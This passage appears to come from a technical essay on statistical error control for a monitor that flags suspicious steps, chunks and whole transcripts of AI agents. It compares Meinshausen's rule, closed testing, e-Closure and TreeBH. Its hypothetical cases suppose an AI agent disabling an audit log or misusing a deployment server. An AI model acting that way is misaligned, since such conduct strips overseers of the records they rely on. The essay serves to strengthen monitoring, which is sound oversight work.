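Adding levels doesn't change the thresholds at the bottom. If the monitor halved the transcript six times instead of splitting it by eight twice, the thresholds would start at 0.05 for the whole transcript, fall to 0.025 and then 0.0125, and still end at 0.00078 for a single step. A Bonferroni correction for all 73 nodes in the eight-way split would set a threshold of 0.00068 for every node, including the whole transcript.

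The step threshold is also what Bonferroni would give if the monitor tested only the 64 steps. Since the chunk and the transcript must pass too, Meinshausen's rule never flags a step that Bonferroni would miss. Its advantage is that it can report a chunk when no single step is suspicious enough. According to *Hierarchical testing of variable importance*, the rule is about as good as a refined Bonferroni method at finding single variables and far better at finding groups.

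Branching still makes bad nodes much harder to catch. If a bad node scores three standard deviations above the clean average, a 5% test on a fixed path would catch it 91% of the time, a test at the chunk threshold 69% of the time, and a test at the step threshold 44% of the time.

Mandozzi and Bühlmann (2013), in *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables*, express a version of the rule as adjusted p-values. To apply it, the monitor multiplies each node's p-value by m/|C|, then assigns each node the largest result on the path from the top of the tree down to that node. Suppose the p-values are 0.001 for the transcript, 0.0004 for chunk 6 and 0.0003 for step 43. The multiplied values are 0.001, 0.0032 and 0.019, so step 43 gets 0.019 and passes at any FWER limit of 1.9% or more. If chunk 6 had a p-value of 0.01 instead, its multiplied value would be 0.08.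 Step 43 would then get at least 0.08, so the monitor couldn't report it at a 5% limit, however small its own p-value was.

### Why ordinary p-values are enough

Meinshausen's rule can use ordinary p-values at every level because it limits errors over all transcripts, even though those p-values are no longer valid among flagged transcripts alone. To flag a clean chunk, the monitor has to open the transcript and then find a p-value of 0.00625 or less for the chunk. Over all transcripts, a clean chunk has a p-value that low at most 0.625% of the time, so the monitor can't flag it more often than that.

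The proof holds however the tests depend on each other, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of the separate errors. So the chunk test can use the same text that triggered the transcript's flag. If the errors of the 64 steps were independent, the company could raise the step threshold only from 0.00078 to 0.00080. If the errors tended to occur together, it could raise the threshold further, because the sum counts an outcome with several errors once for each error.

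A limit over all transcripts guarantees little about the flagged ones, as the eight-segment example showed for Bonferroni. In that example, Meinshausen's rule with α = 0.01 would set the segment threshold at 0.00125, so nearly every clean transcript that the monitor flagged would still contain a falsely flagged segment. A company that wants a guarantee for flagged transcripts needs conditional p-values or a reference set of false flags.

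The limit also applies to each transcript separately. At α = 0.05, a monitor that reads 10,000 clean transcripts could raise false alarms in 500 of them. Limiting the chance of even one false alarm across all 10,000 would require thresholds 10,000 times smaller. Lynch and Guo call FWER control too conservative for large-scale testing, which is why methods such as TreeBH limit the FDR instead.

### Clean segments inside a bad transcript

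Weak control is an easy standard for a search to meet. Suppose the monitor tests the transcript at 5%, then tests every chunk and step it opens at 5% too. If the entire transcript is clean, the FWER is at most 5%, because the search ends unless the first test raises a false alarm. This would be true even if the monitor flagged every step it opened. But on the transcript with the disabled audit log, testing at 5% throughout gives a 51% chance of flagging something clean.

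Meinshausen's rule provides strong control, so the 5% limit covers both transcripts. A threshold on a transcript's maximum score, as in E-valuator, provides only weak control. The difference matters because a reviewer who sees a false finding first may close the case before reaching the real one.

Strong control is also harder to justify for a real monitor, because it requires the p-values of clean steps to be valid even when neighbouring steps are bad. If a bad step 43 makes the p-value of a clean step 42 too low, Meinshausen's thresholds guarantee the 5% limit only on wholly clean transcripts.

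### Inheriting the thresholds of flagged nodes

Meinshausen's rule leaves some of the 5% unused once the monitor has found something. After the monitor flags step 43, that step's 0.00078 is no longer needed. *The Inheritance Procedure* (Goeman and Finos, 2012) passes it on to other nodes. *A Tutorial on the Inheritance Procedure for Multiple Testing of Tree-structured Hypotheses* (Kuerban, 2013) explains the method in terms of wealth and heirs.

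At the start, the transcript holds the whole 0.05 and every other node holds zero. When the monitor flags a node, its share passes to its children in proportion to the number of steps they cover. The eight chunks therefore get 0.00625 each, and if the monitor flags chunk 6, its eight steps get 0.00078 each. Up to this point, the thresholds are the same as Meinshausen's. But when the monitor flags step 43, which has no children, its share goes to the other seven steps in the chunk, and their thresholds rise to 0.00089 each. If the monitor flags all eight steps, the chunk's 0.00625 goes to the other seven chunks, which then hold 0.0071 each. The monitor retests the nodes whose thresholds have risen and continues until it finds nothing new.

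Goeman and Solari (2010), in *The Sequential Rejection Principle of Familywise Error Control*, prove that relaxing a threshold after a success is safe under two conditions. First, once the monitor has flagged every bad node and no clean one, the chance that the next round of tests flags any clean node must be at most α. Second, extra flags must never make the thresholds for the remaining nodes stricter. Earlier thresholds are therefore at least as strict as those used once all the bad nodes are flagged, so if the tests at that stage raise no false alarm, no earlier test did either.

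In the 64-step case, the monitor reaches this point after flagging the transcript, chunk 6 and step 43. Seven chunks then have 0.00625 each and seven steps have 0.00089 each, for a total of exactly 0.05. The second condition must hold for any two sets of flags where one contains the other, even if they could never occur in the same search. Goeman and Solari give a counterexample in which thresholds never become stricter during any actual search, but the FWER still exceeds its limit.

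An extended version of the procedure sets a threshold of 0.00089 for each of the eight steps in chunk 6 once the monitor flags that chunk. If the flag is correct, at least one step is bad, so at most seven are clean, and seven thresholds of 0.00089 add up to about 0.00625, the threshold for the whole chunk. In a tree that splits every node in two, the same reasoning doubles the threshold for single steps. The reasoning fails when a chunk is harmful only as a whole, since all eight steps could then be clean. Meinshausen's original thresholds remain valid in that case, because the proof assumes only that every part of a clean node is clean.

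These refinements help little when a transcript has one fault. Raising the threshold from 0.00078 to 0.00089 increases the chance of catching a step three standard deviations above average from 44% to 45%. The refinements help more when an agent does many bad things in one place. If the monitor has flagged seven steps of a chunk, it can test the eighth at a threshold of 0.00625. According to Kuerban, Goeman and Finos argue that findings clustered this way are easier to interpret.

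The shares can be unequal. A company could give steps that run commands three times the weight of steps that only read files. With 16 command steps and 48 reading steps, the thresholds would be 0.0016 and 0.0005, respectively. The company has to set the weights without looking at the monitor's scores. *Efficient multiple testing for large structured problems* (Meijer, 2015) generalizes Meinshausen's method from trees to structures in which a node can have several parents. That would allow chunks to overlap, so if the agent writes a script at step 40 and runs it at step 41, at least one chunk would contain both steps.

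### Closed testing

These rules all require the company to set the structure before the search. An investigator, whether a person or another AI model, might prefer to follow a lead, for example by collecting every step that touched the deployment server. Closed testing, which dates from 1976, allows this by testing every possible combination of segments.

Three segments A, B and C form seven combinations. Each combination has its own test of whether all its segments are clean, and every test runs at the full 5% level. The investigator may flag segment A only if all four combinations that include A (A, AB, AC and ABC) fail their tests.

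One of the seven tests covers the combination of exactly those segments that are really clean. When that test passes, the investigator can't flag any clean segment, because each of them belongs to that combination. The test wrongly fails at most 5% of the time, so the FWER is at most 5%. This is strong control, and it holds for any valid tests of the combinations.

Suppose the p-values are 0.03 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.40 for C. Simes's rule, which needs positive dependence, gives these results:

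| Combination | Simes p-value | Fails at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.045 | yes |
| A and B | 0.03 | yes |
| A and C | 0.06 | no |
| B and C | 0.06 | no |
| A | 0.03 | yes |
| B | 0.03 | yes |
| C | 0.40 | no |

The investigator can't flag A because A and C together pass, and can't flag B for the same reason. If A had a p-value of 0.02, the combination of A and C would have a p-value of 0.04. All four combinations that include A would then fail, and the investigator could flag A.

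With 64 steps there are about 18 billion billion combinations. The monitor doesn't have to score each one, because Simes's rule needs only the p-values of the 64 steps. Goeman and Solari point out that the investigator can also start from the full set and test a smaller set only after every larger set containing it has failed. For common ways of combining p-values, there are shortcuts that avoid listing the combinations.

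### Counting bad steps in any set

Even with no flags, the investigator can report with 95% confidence that at least one of A and B is bad, but can't tell which. The combinations that passed are AC, BC and C, and none of them includes both A and B. So A and B can't both be clean unless the one dangerous test went wrong.

Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, credit the general version to Genovese and Wasserman in 2006 and Goeman and Solari in 2011. For any set R of segments, the number of bad ones is at least

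d(R) = the smallest number of segments in R that lie outside S, over all combinations S that passed.

This bound is correct for every possible R at once with probability at least 95%. The proof is the same as before. If the combination of all the clean segments passed, it is one of the S in the formula, and the segments of R outside it are exactly the bad ones. Because the bounds hold simultaneously, the investigator can look at everything first, choose any set, and change it as often as they like. Goeman, Solari and Meijer provide software that computes the matching upper bound on the number of clean items in *Multiple Testing Methods for Exploratory Research*.

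Suppose six of the 64 steps touched the deployment server. Each has a p-value of 0.002, and the other 58 steps all have p-values above 0.05. Neither Bonferroni nor closed testing with Simes's rule flags any of the six individually. But every combination that includes three or more of the six fails. A combination that passes can therefore include at most two, so at least four of the six steps are bad. Any three of the six must include at least one bad step, but the test can't show that any particular pair does.

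This approach also needs less calibration data, since a p-value of 0.002 takes 499 clean steps instead of 1,279. However, it depends on Simes's rule. With Bonferroni, every combination of more than 25 steps would pass, including some that contain all six, so the bound would be zero.

Xu and colleagues note that Simes's rule requires positive dependence only among the clean items, a weaker condition than PRDS. Calibration is the bigger concern in this example. If the calibration set consists mostly of steps in harmless environments, the six low p-values could all come from the same mistake.

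### Choosing among reports with a limited FDR

An ordinary FDR limit isn't guaranteed to hold after this kind of selection. Suppose a list of 100 flags contains ten false ones, and a reviewer picks out the ten flags that involve payroll. All ten could be false, even though the FDR limit for the full list was 10%.

In 2025, two groups of statisticians found a general method for deciding which selections are safe, and they have since merged their papers into the one by Xu and colleagues, revised in July 2026. Their e-Closure Principle replaces the test of each combination S with an e-value, eₛ. The investigator may report a set R at level α if, for every S,

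(number of segments in both R and S) / (number of segments in R) ≤ α × eₛ.

The left side is the share of the report that would be false if S were exactly the set of clean segments. Nobody knows which segments are clean, so the report has to satisfy the inequality for every S. For the true set of clean segments, eₛ averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most α. The same e-value limits the false share of every permitted report, so the FDR stays at or below α even if the investigator sees the data and picks the worst report.

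Suppose segments A, B and C have e-values of 40, 10 and 10, a combination's e-value is the average of its members' e-values, and α is 5%. The investigator may report A alone, A with B, or A with C, but not all three. If B and C were both clean, two-thirds of a report naming all three would be false, so the average e-value of B and C would have to be at least 13.3, and it is 10. B can be reported with A, although its e-value is below the usual requirement of 20 at α = 5%, because the evidence against A is so strong.

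A report with one segment is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so its FDR and FWER are the same. Xu and colleagues prove that the set of all segments that could be reported alone has an FWER of at most α. After seeing the results, the investigator could therefore decide to present A as a firm finding and B as a tentative one. But because averaging dilutes the evidence, a firm finding among 64 steps can require an e-value of 1,280.

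Xu and colleagues also prove that every method that limits the FDR is a special case of their principle. They use this result to improve older methods, including the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which allows any dependence between p-values by dividing the Benjamini-Hochberg limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. On the 15 outcomes of the heart attack trial at a 10% limit, the original procedure finds three differences and the improved version finds five. The investigator can still choose only the original three.

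If the e-values were computed without reference to α, the investigator can choose α afterwards. The guarantee is then that the false share divided by the chosen level is at most 1 on average. Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, explain that running an ordinary procedure at many levels and keeping the best result doesn't provide this guarantee. On a clean transcript, every flag is false, so someone who lowered the level to 1% and still had a flag would have a false share of 1 and a ratio of 100.

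They applied the idea to knockoffs, a method that finds relevant variables by comparing each one with an artificial decoy. At a 20% FDR limit, the standard version must select either at least five variables or none. In simulations with only three relevant variables, it selected none in 1,490 of 2,000 runs. In those runs, the new version selected 3.27 variables on average, at an average level of 31%. In the other 510, it made the same selections as the standard version, at an average level of 17.8% instead of 20%. These simulations resemble a transcript with few faults, where a fixed FDR limit can leave a reviewer with no findings, though a level of 31% is still a weak basis for an accusation.

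### The closed Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

*A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) presents a substantial improvement to the procedure itself, which Xu and colleagues didn't find. The closed version never flags fewer items than the original. It limits the FDR under PRDS or a weaker condition, and if that condition fails by some factor, the limit rises by at most the same factor. In simulations that violated PRDS, the factor never exceeded 1.1, which would raise a 5% limit to 5.5%.

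The new procedure flags more items than the original when many are bad. On a dataset with 4,919 hypotheses and a 10% limit, it makes 1,856 discoveries, compared with 1,728 for the original. On the heart attack trial, it makes the same nine discoveries as the original.

The closed procedure would rarely help with a single transcript. With m tests, it can differ noticeably from the original only with at least √m flags, which is eight for 64 steps. With fewer flags, it does the same as an older variant that divides by 63 instead of 64 once the original has flagged something. If the original flags nothing, the closed procedure also flags nothing.

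The closed procedure also offers almost no choice after the investigator sees the results. Goeman gives an example with seven p-values, tested at a 5% level: 0.014, 0.014, 0.029, 0.029, 0.05, 0.094 and 0.10. The original procedure flags the first two and the closed one flags the first six. The only other report the closed procedure allows replaces the sixth item with the seventh. An investigator who has committed to it loses the guarantee by shortening the report to the five strongest items or returning to the original two. In general, every permitted report has the same number of items, and the investigator can only exchange items with similar p-values. Goeman calls this freedom "essentially negligible". The simultaneous bounds better suit an investigator who wants to choose steps freely after reading the transcript, because they cover every set of steps, but they often guarantee fewer bad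 ones.

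## Limiting the share of false accusations across many transcripts

A company whose monitor reads thousands of transcripts a week can accept some false accusations if most of the accusations that reach its reviewers are correct. Controlling the FDR limits the expected share that are false. Pooling every step of every transcript into one Benjamini-Hochberg test would limit that share among flagged steps, but reviewers open transcripts, and most of the transcripts they receive could still be clean.

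### How one blatant transcript implicates others

Suppose the monitor reads 1,000 transcripts of 100 steps each, with an FDR limit of 10%. In one transcript, the agent misbehaved in 90 steps, all with p-values close to zero. Every other step in the 1,000 transcripts is clean.

The pooled test flags about 100 steps, which makes its p-value cutoff 0.10 × 100/100,000 = 0.0001. About ten of the 99,910 clean steps have p-values below that by chance, so about 10% of the flags are false, which is the rate the company asked for. But only ten of the clean steps are in the blatant transcript, so nearly all the false flags are in other transcripts, usually one in each. The reviewers therefore receive about eleven transcripts, ten of which are clean.

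Without the blatant transcript in the batch, a lone suspicious step would have needed a p-value of at most 0.000001 to be flagged. The 90 correct flags made that threshold a hundred times higher, so unrelated agents could be flagged on weaker evidence.

Geneticists have the same difficulty when they test many DNA variants against many traits and report a list of variants. In *Many phenotypes without many false discoveries*, Peterson, Bogomolov and colleagues simulated 3,000 variants and 100 traits. Sixty variants affected 25 traits each, and the others affected none. A pooled test kept the overall share of false findings within its 5% limit, but not the share of reported variants that were false. If it had found all 1,500 real effects, it would also have reported about 79 false ones, nearly all for variants that affect no trait, so more than half of the reported variants would have been false.

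Testing each transcript separately doesn't limit the share of accusations that are false across the whole batch. With a 10% limit on the chance of a false accusation in each transcript, about 100 of 1,000 clean transcripts would contain one. In the genetic simulation, separate tests at 5% would implicate about 147 of the 2,940 inactive variants, more than twice the number of active variants.

### Yekutieli's tree procedure

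*Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology* (Yekutieli, 2008) proposed an early general method for trees. The method treats the children of each node as a family and tests a family only after flagging its parent. Within each family, it runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, using the same false discovery rate level at every depth of the tree.

The guarantee depends on which flags count. Suppose the monitor correctly flags the transcript and chunk 6, but flags step 42 instead of step 43. The full-tree FDR counts every flag, so one in three is false. The level-restricted FDR counts only the flags at one level, and the only step-level flag is false. Yekutieli also considered an outer-node FDR, which counts only the most specific flag on each branch.

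Sankaran, who wrote software for the procedure, says the full-tree FDR is typically up to three times the level used in each family. To keep the full-tree FDR at 5%, Lynch and Guo tested each family at 1.74%, which is 5% divided by about 2.9. A company that wanted a full-tree FDR of 10% would test each family at about 3.5%.

The procedure can test at a constant level because it assumes that p-values are independent across the tree. Under that assumption, a clean chunk that the monitor opened by mistake gets a fresh test, which wrongly flags a step only 3.5% of the time. Rereading the same text isn't a fresh test. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) calls the independence requirement a limitation, and *Hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) concludes that Yekutieli's results can't be relied on when the same data are used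 at every level of the tree. The method suits a search that gathers new evidence at each stage, for example by running a different script on each suspicious step.

### Averaging over the flagged transcripts

Benjamini and Bogomolov accounted for reused evidence by making the later tests stricter in *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011) and *Selective inference on multiple families of hypotheses* (2014).

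They first measure the bias in an example where every null hypothesis is true. An analyst selects a family if any of its p-values is below 0.05, then tests it with a Bonferroni correction at 5%. With 100 hypotheses in each family, the analyst selects 99% of the families, and on average 4.9% of those selected contain a false alarm. With two hypotheses in each, the analyst selects only 10% of the families, and on average 51% of those selected contain a false alarm. A monitor that flags 1% of its transcripts is even more selective.

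Their correction is simple. If the monitor flags R out of m transcripts, it should test the parts of each at level

R × q/m

instead of q. The average error over the flagged transcripts is then at most q, where the average counts as zero if the monitor flags nothing.

The proof bounds each transcript's contribution to the average error separately. Suppose the monitor flags a transcript along with k − 1 others. It then tests that transcript's parts at level kq/m, which keeps the expected error within the transcript to at most kq/m. Each flagged transcript makes up 1/k of the average, so this one contributes at most q/m. All m transcripts together therefore contribute at most q.

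This argument holds only if p-values from different transcripts are independent and the selection rule is what Benjamini and Bogomolov call simple. Under a simple rule, changing a flagged transcript's p-values does not change how many transcripts the monitor flags, as long as that transcript stays flagged. A fixed threshold and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure are both simple rules. Within a transcript, the p-values can depend on each other in any way the chosen test allows.

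The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor reached its verdict, and the correction needs only the number of flags. So unlike an exact conditional p-value, the correction also works for a language model that reads the whole transcript. If the monitor judges each transcript separately and flags 20 out of 1,000, the company tests inside the flagged transcripts at 0.002 to get an average of 10%.

The company can also choose which error to average. If it averages the share of false flags in each transcript, three transcripts with shares of 4%, 5% and 6% have an acceptable average of 5%. If it counts transcripts with any false flag, the same three transcripts have an error of 100%. Reviewers who tend to close a case after one bad lead need this stricter version, which requires a method that limits the FWER inside each transcript, such as Meinshausen's rule. At level 0.002, that rule would test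 chunks at 0.00025 and steps at 0.000031.

The average share of false findings per transcript can be much higher or lower than the pooled share. Benjamini and Bogomolov give an example with 40 selected families. In 36 of them, there is one finding and it is correct. The other four have ten findings each, half of them false. The average share is 5%, but 20 of the 76 findings, or 26%, are false. In their opposite example, 20 families each have one correct and one false finding, and another 20 each have 18 correct findings and no false ones. The pooled share is then 5% and the average is 25%. The average suits reviewers who examine one transcript at a time, while the pooled share is more relevant if they spend most of their time checking individual steps.

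Peterson and colleagues applied the correction to flowering in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, with 216,130 genetic variants and 23 traits. They first ran the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on the variants, using Simes p-values, and then tested the traits of each selected variant at the reduced level. At 5%, this found fewer variants than the pooled test (131 against 139) but more links between variants and traits (174 against 161).

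The eight variants that only the pooled test reported each affected a single trait. In another simulation, with 1,000 variants that affected 25 traits each and 500 that affected one, Peterson and colleagues found that the two-stage method had more power overall but was worse at detecting the single-trait variants. In the pooled test, the variants with many effects had made the threshold more lenient for the single-trait variants, and the two-stage method removes that leniency. A monitor that looks for one bad step per transcript has the same disadvantage under the two-stage method.

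### Selective FDR and the TreeBH algorithm

TreeBH extends this correction to any number of levels. Bogomolov and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2017 and published the final version in 2021. It limits the selective FDR, which they define from the bottom of the tree upwards:

1. Each flagged step gets an error of 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is bad.
2. Each flagged chunk gets the average error of its flagged steps, or 0 if it has none.
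3. Each flagged transcript gets the average error of its flagged chunks, again with 0 if it has none.
4. The average over the flagged transcripts is the selective error of the batch, and the selective FDR is the expected value of that average.

Suppose the monitor flags two transcripts. In transcript A, it flags four steps in one chunk, all correctly, and two in another chunk, one of them wrongly. The chunks have errors of 0 and 1/2, so the transcript's error is their average, 1/4. In transcript B, it flags only one step, which is clean, so the error is 1. Averaging the two transcripts gives the batch a selective error of 5/8, or about 63%, although only two of the seven flagged steps are false.

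The false flag in transcript B accounts for half of the total weight, and the one in transcript A accounts for only an eighth. A false flag counts for less when the monitor has flagged many other things along the same path. In the opening example, the pooled error is 10% and the selective error is 10/11, or 91%.

The algorithm works downwards. It runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on the transcripts at level q and then on the children of every flagged node, each family separately. The level for a family is q multiplied by the fraction flagged at every stage above it. For the steps of a chunk, this gives

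q × (share of transcripts flagged) × (share of that transcript's chunks flagged).

The table follows one branch with q = 10%. The monitor flags 20 of 1,000 transcripts, then two of the eight chunks in one flagged transcript, then one of the eight steps in one of those flagged chunks.

| Family | Flagged | Benjamini-Hochberg level | Resulting p-value cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 transcripts | 20 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
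| 8 chunks of one transcript | 2 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| 8 steps of one chunk | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0000625 |

The p-value cutoff for a step can be lower than the level in the third column. At level 0.0005, a step that is the only one flagged in its chunk must have a p-value of 0.0000625 or less, an eighth of that level. A conformal p-value can be that low only with at least 15,999 clean calibration steps. If the monitor flags one chunk instead of two, the cutoff halves and the company needs at least 31,999 steps.

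Each cutoff in the table becomes the level for the next family down. Since Simes's rule uses the same thresholds as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a monitor that computes the parents' p-values with it always flags a chunk in a flagged transcript and a step in that chunk. Bogomolov and colleagues call this consonance. It means that a reviewer never receives a flagged transcript without a step to look at. (It also means that a wrongly flagged transcript always comes with a wrongly accused step.)

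TreeBH is no stricter than pooling when every flagged transcript has only one flagged step. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts have one flagged step each, and every transcript has 64 steps, TreeBH's cutoff for a step is 0.10 × (20/1,000) × (1/8) × (1/8), or about 0.000031. The pooled test has the same cutoff, 0.10 × 20/64,000. The methods differ when some transcripts have many flags, because the pooled test counts every flag and TreeBH mostly counts transcripts.

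In the opening example, the blatant transcript would therefore count once instead of 90 times. To also report a single step from another transcript, TreeBH would need that step's p-value to be 0.000002 or lower, a cutoff fifty times stricter than the pooled one. The expected share of clean transcripts in the report would fall from about 91% to 10%. The cutoff inside the blatant transcript would barely change, so the monitor would still find nearly all of the 90 bad steps.

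### What the theorems assume

The main theorem concerns p-values built from the bottom up. It assumes that the step p-values of the whole batch are PRDS, that a parent is clean exactly when all its children are, that each parent's p-value comes from Simes's rule, and that every level has the same target q. The selective FDR is then at most q at every level. If the company uses another combining rule whose result never falls when a child's p-value rises, such as Fisher's, positive dependence guarantees this limit only for steps.

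Another theorem allows error rates other than the FDR, such as the chance of any false flag within a family. It assumes that the step p-values in each family are independent of those in every other family. A three-level tree almost certainly violates this assumption, because the steps of chunk 5 and chunk 6 share a user, a task and a server. The company can avoid this by leaving out the chunks and placing all 64 steps directly under their transcript. Then only different transcripts need to be independent, which is much more plausible, and a Bonferroni correction inside each transcript remains valid however its steps depend on each other.

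Transcripts that share a calibration set aren't fully independent, but the main theorem permits that kind of dependence. Transcripts from one faulty deployment might depend on each other more strongly.

The 2017 preprint by Bogomolov and colleagues also covers monitors that avoid scoring every step by testing each level separately and opening a segment only after flagging its parent. For these monitors, all the p-values must be valid, and the transcripts' p-values must be PRDS among themselves. A clean step's p-value must have the same kind of positive dependence with those of the other steps in its chunk, the other chunks in its transcript and the other transcripts. It can depend in any way on the p-values of its own chunk and transcript, so the step test can reuse the text that caused the flag, as it can under Meinshausen's rule. As under that rule, the guarantee fails when a bad step makes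 the p-values of its clean neighbours too low.

For p-values with unknown dependence, the preprint divides every significance level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the factor that Benjamini and Yekutieli use for a single family. n is the product of the family sizes from the top of the tree down to the family being tested. The factor grows only with the logarithm of n, but n soon becomes large further down the tree.

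| Family | n | Level divided by | Level with the same flags as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.013 |
| Chunks | 8,000 | 9.6 | 0.00021 |
| Steps | 64,000 | 11.6 | 0.000043 |

A lone flagged step would now need a p-value of about 0.000005, which takes roughly 186,000 clean calibration steps. The parents' p-values also need to be adjusted, using either Bonferroni or a corrected version of Simes's rule. Bonferroni is the better choice unless about a quarter of the eight children are bad. Each level has a larger divisor than the one above it, so the monitor can open a chunk and find nothing to report.

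Bogomolov and colleagues doubt that most applications need this version, citing their simulations and how well the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates dependence. But their simulations used genetic data and didn't include a monitor that ranks steps against each other. For such a monitor, scoring the steps in separate calls seems a better remedy than dividing by 11.6.

### Comparisons with pooled testing and the p-filter

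The p-filter (Foygel Barber and Ramdas, 2016) is another way to protect several levels at once. It accepts any number of groupings of the same hypotheses and limits the FDR for each grouping. In a monitor, it could limit both the share of clean transcripts among flagged transcripts and the share of clean steps among flagged steps. That would prevent the ten false accusations in the opening example.

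The p-filter doesn't control how errors are spread among the flagged transcripts. Suppose the monitor correctly flags ten transcripts. One has 90 correctly flagged steps, and the other nine each have one correctly flagged step and one falsely flagged step. No transcript is falsely flagged, and only nine of the 108 flagged steps, or 8%, are false. The p-filter's limits permit this, but the selective error, which is the average share of false flags within each flagged transcript, is 45%. A reviewer who opens one of the nine transcripts has an even chance of starting with the wrong step.

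Bogomolov and colleagues built a simulation around this difference. It has six groups at the top, each with six subgroups. Five subgroups in each group contain two hypotheses and the sixth contains 90, for 600 hypotheses in all. One of the large subgroups consists entirely of real effects. They set every limit at 10% and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The pooled test exceeded the limit for groups, subgroups and the selective FDR. The p-filter versions did not keep all of the selective rates within their limits. TreeBH stayed within its limits and had the most power at the two lower levels. At the top level, only the pooled test found substantially more than TreeBH, but it did not control false findings there.

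This example favours TreeBH, since five of the six groups contain real effects and many subgroups are almost entirely real or entirely null. A second simulation used a 100 × 100 grid of hypotheses with 465 real effects, and set error-rate limits of 20%. A version of the p-filter given the same nested groups as TreeBH kept all the error rates within their limits but had less power for single hypotheses. Bogomolov and colleagues say many of the differences were small.

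The simulation closest to monitoring tests 8,713 genetic variants, only 50 of which have any effect, against 250 genes in five tissues. The p-filter didn't finish these tests, about 10.9 million in all, within 24 hours. TreeBH stayed at least approximately within its 5% limits, unlike the pooled test. The two-level method of Benjamini and Bogomolov had error rates and power similar to TreeBH's. When so few variants matter, the correction for selecting them is already severe, and TreeBH's extra level adds little. For a company with one bad transcript in 1,000, this is another reason to consider the simpler two-level tree.

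In a study of gene regulation across 44 human tissues, TreeBH was stricter than the pooled test about variants, reporting 45,000 instead of 86,000, but more lenient about tissues, finding an average of 5.4 instead of 3.5 for each link between a variant and a gene. In a study of gut bacteria and colorectal cancer, it selected 19 of 496 types of bacteria, while an ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg test selected 33. TreeBH found four species that the ordinary test missed. Of the eleven species that only the ordinary test found, ten had no species name. Nobody knows which of these findings are correct, so the studies show which findings TreeBH tends to report but can't measure its accuracy.

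### Where Lynch and Guo gain power

Lynch and Guo target the full-tree FDR, with thresholds that loosen as the number of flags grows. One version assumes positive dependence among all the p-values. A more powerful version also assumes that the p-values at each level are independent of those at other levels. The table gives their cutoffs for the 64-step tree at 5%, when the monitor flags one node at each level.

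| Node | Meinshausen | Lynch and Guo, positive dependence | Lynch and Guo, independent levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chunk | 0.00625 | 0.0069 | 0.0124 |
| Step | 0.00078 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |

A step that scores three standard deviations above average would pass the looser cutoff 57% of the time, compared with 44% under Meinshausen's rule. The gain can be larger in other trees. In a worked example with seven nodes and a 5% limit, Lynch and Guo's positive-dependence version flags two bottom nodes with p-values of 0.03 and 0.05. By then the tree has four flags, as many as it has bottom nodes, so the correction no longer applies. Yekutieli's procedure and Meinshausen's rule flag neither node.

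Their simulations compared the new methods with Yekutieli's on trees with 1,000 bottom nodes. The version with independent levels always had the most power, sometimes twice that of Yekutieli's procedure. The positive-dependence version had more power than Yekutieli's on a tree with two levels but less on one with four. On real data about 3,261 groups of microbes, at a 5% limit, the version with independent levels flagged 1,156 groups, Yekutieli's procedure 230 and the positive-dependence version 118.

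The 1,156 findings are less convincing than they look because the method assumes independent p-values. The p-value for each group of microbes came from the total abundance of its members, so p-values at different levels were probably far from independent. The method did keep the FDR within 5% in simulations that broke this assumption by giving every pair of test statistics a correlation of 0.25 or 0.75. But those simulations don't cover a parent whose evidence consists of its children's evidence.

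The bigger problem for a monitor is that the method counts correct flags on transcripts and chunks when it calculates the share of false flags. If the transcript and chunk 6 are correctly flagged, a false flag on a step is one error among three flags, even though the reviewer sees only the wrong step. In a tree with many transcripts, the flags in one blatant transcript also loosen the step cutoffs in every other flagged transcript. Lynch and Guo's method is useful when correct findings at every level are valuable, as they are in biology, but a correct flag on a chunk does little to help a reviewer who then looks at the wrong step.

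### An average or a guarantee for each case

TreeBH limits an average over the flagged transcripts. The conditional tests described earlier instead limit what *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* calls the selective type I error, which is the error rate of a test given that someone performed it. The earlier example of 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad, illustrates the difference. Each transcript has eight independent segments, and each bad transcript has one bad segment, which scores four standard deviations above average.

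With a conditional test at 5%, the monitor accuses a segment in about 50 of the 999 clean transcripts that it flagged and finds the bad segment in about 57 of the 100 bad transcripts. The 5% limit holds for each clean transcript, yet nearly half of the accused transcripts are clean. TreeBH at 10% would find the bad segment in only about 33 transcripts, but it would accuse a segment in only about four clean ones.

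Reviewers who read about 50 transcripts a week would probably prefer the 37 accusations from TreeBH to the 107 from the conditional test. Limiting the average share of false accusations suits triage, because the reviewers treat each accusation as a lead and the company cares how many leads are worth following. But in this example a segment needs an ordinary p-value of about 0.0000046 to be accused, and getting a p-value that small requires more than 200,000 clean calibration segments.

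The two approaches can also be combined. The company could compute a conditional p-value for each of the 1,089 flagged transcripts, using a reference set of earlier false flags, and then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10%. In this example, with roughly 300 false flags in the reference set, it would find about as many bad transcripts as TreeBH. Bogomolov and colleagues also note that conditional tests can have more power where they are available, but leave open how to extend them to deeper trees.

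The average error is a poor guide to whether a single agent was falsely accused. Suppose the monitor reports 20 transcripts and gets every accusation right in the 18 where the misconduct is obvious, but every accusation wrong in the two borderline ones. The average error is 10%, as promised, but that doesn't help someone decide whether to trust an accusation in a borderline transcript.

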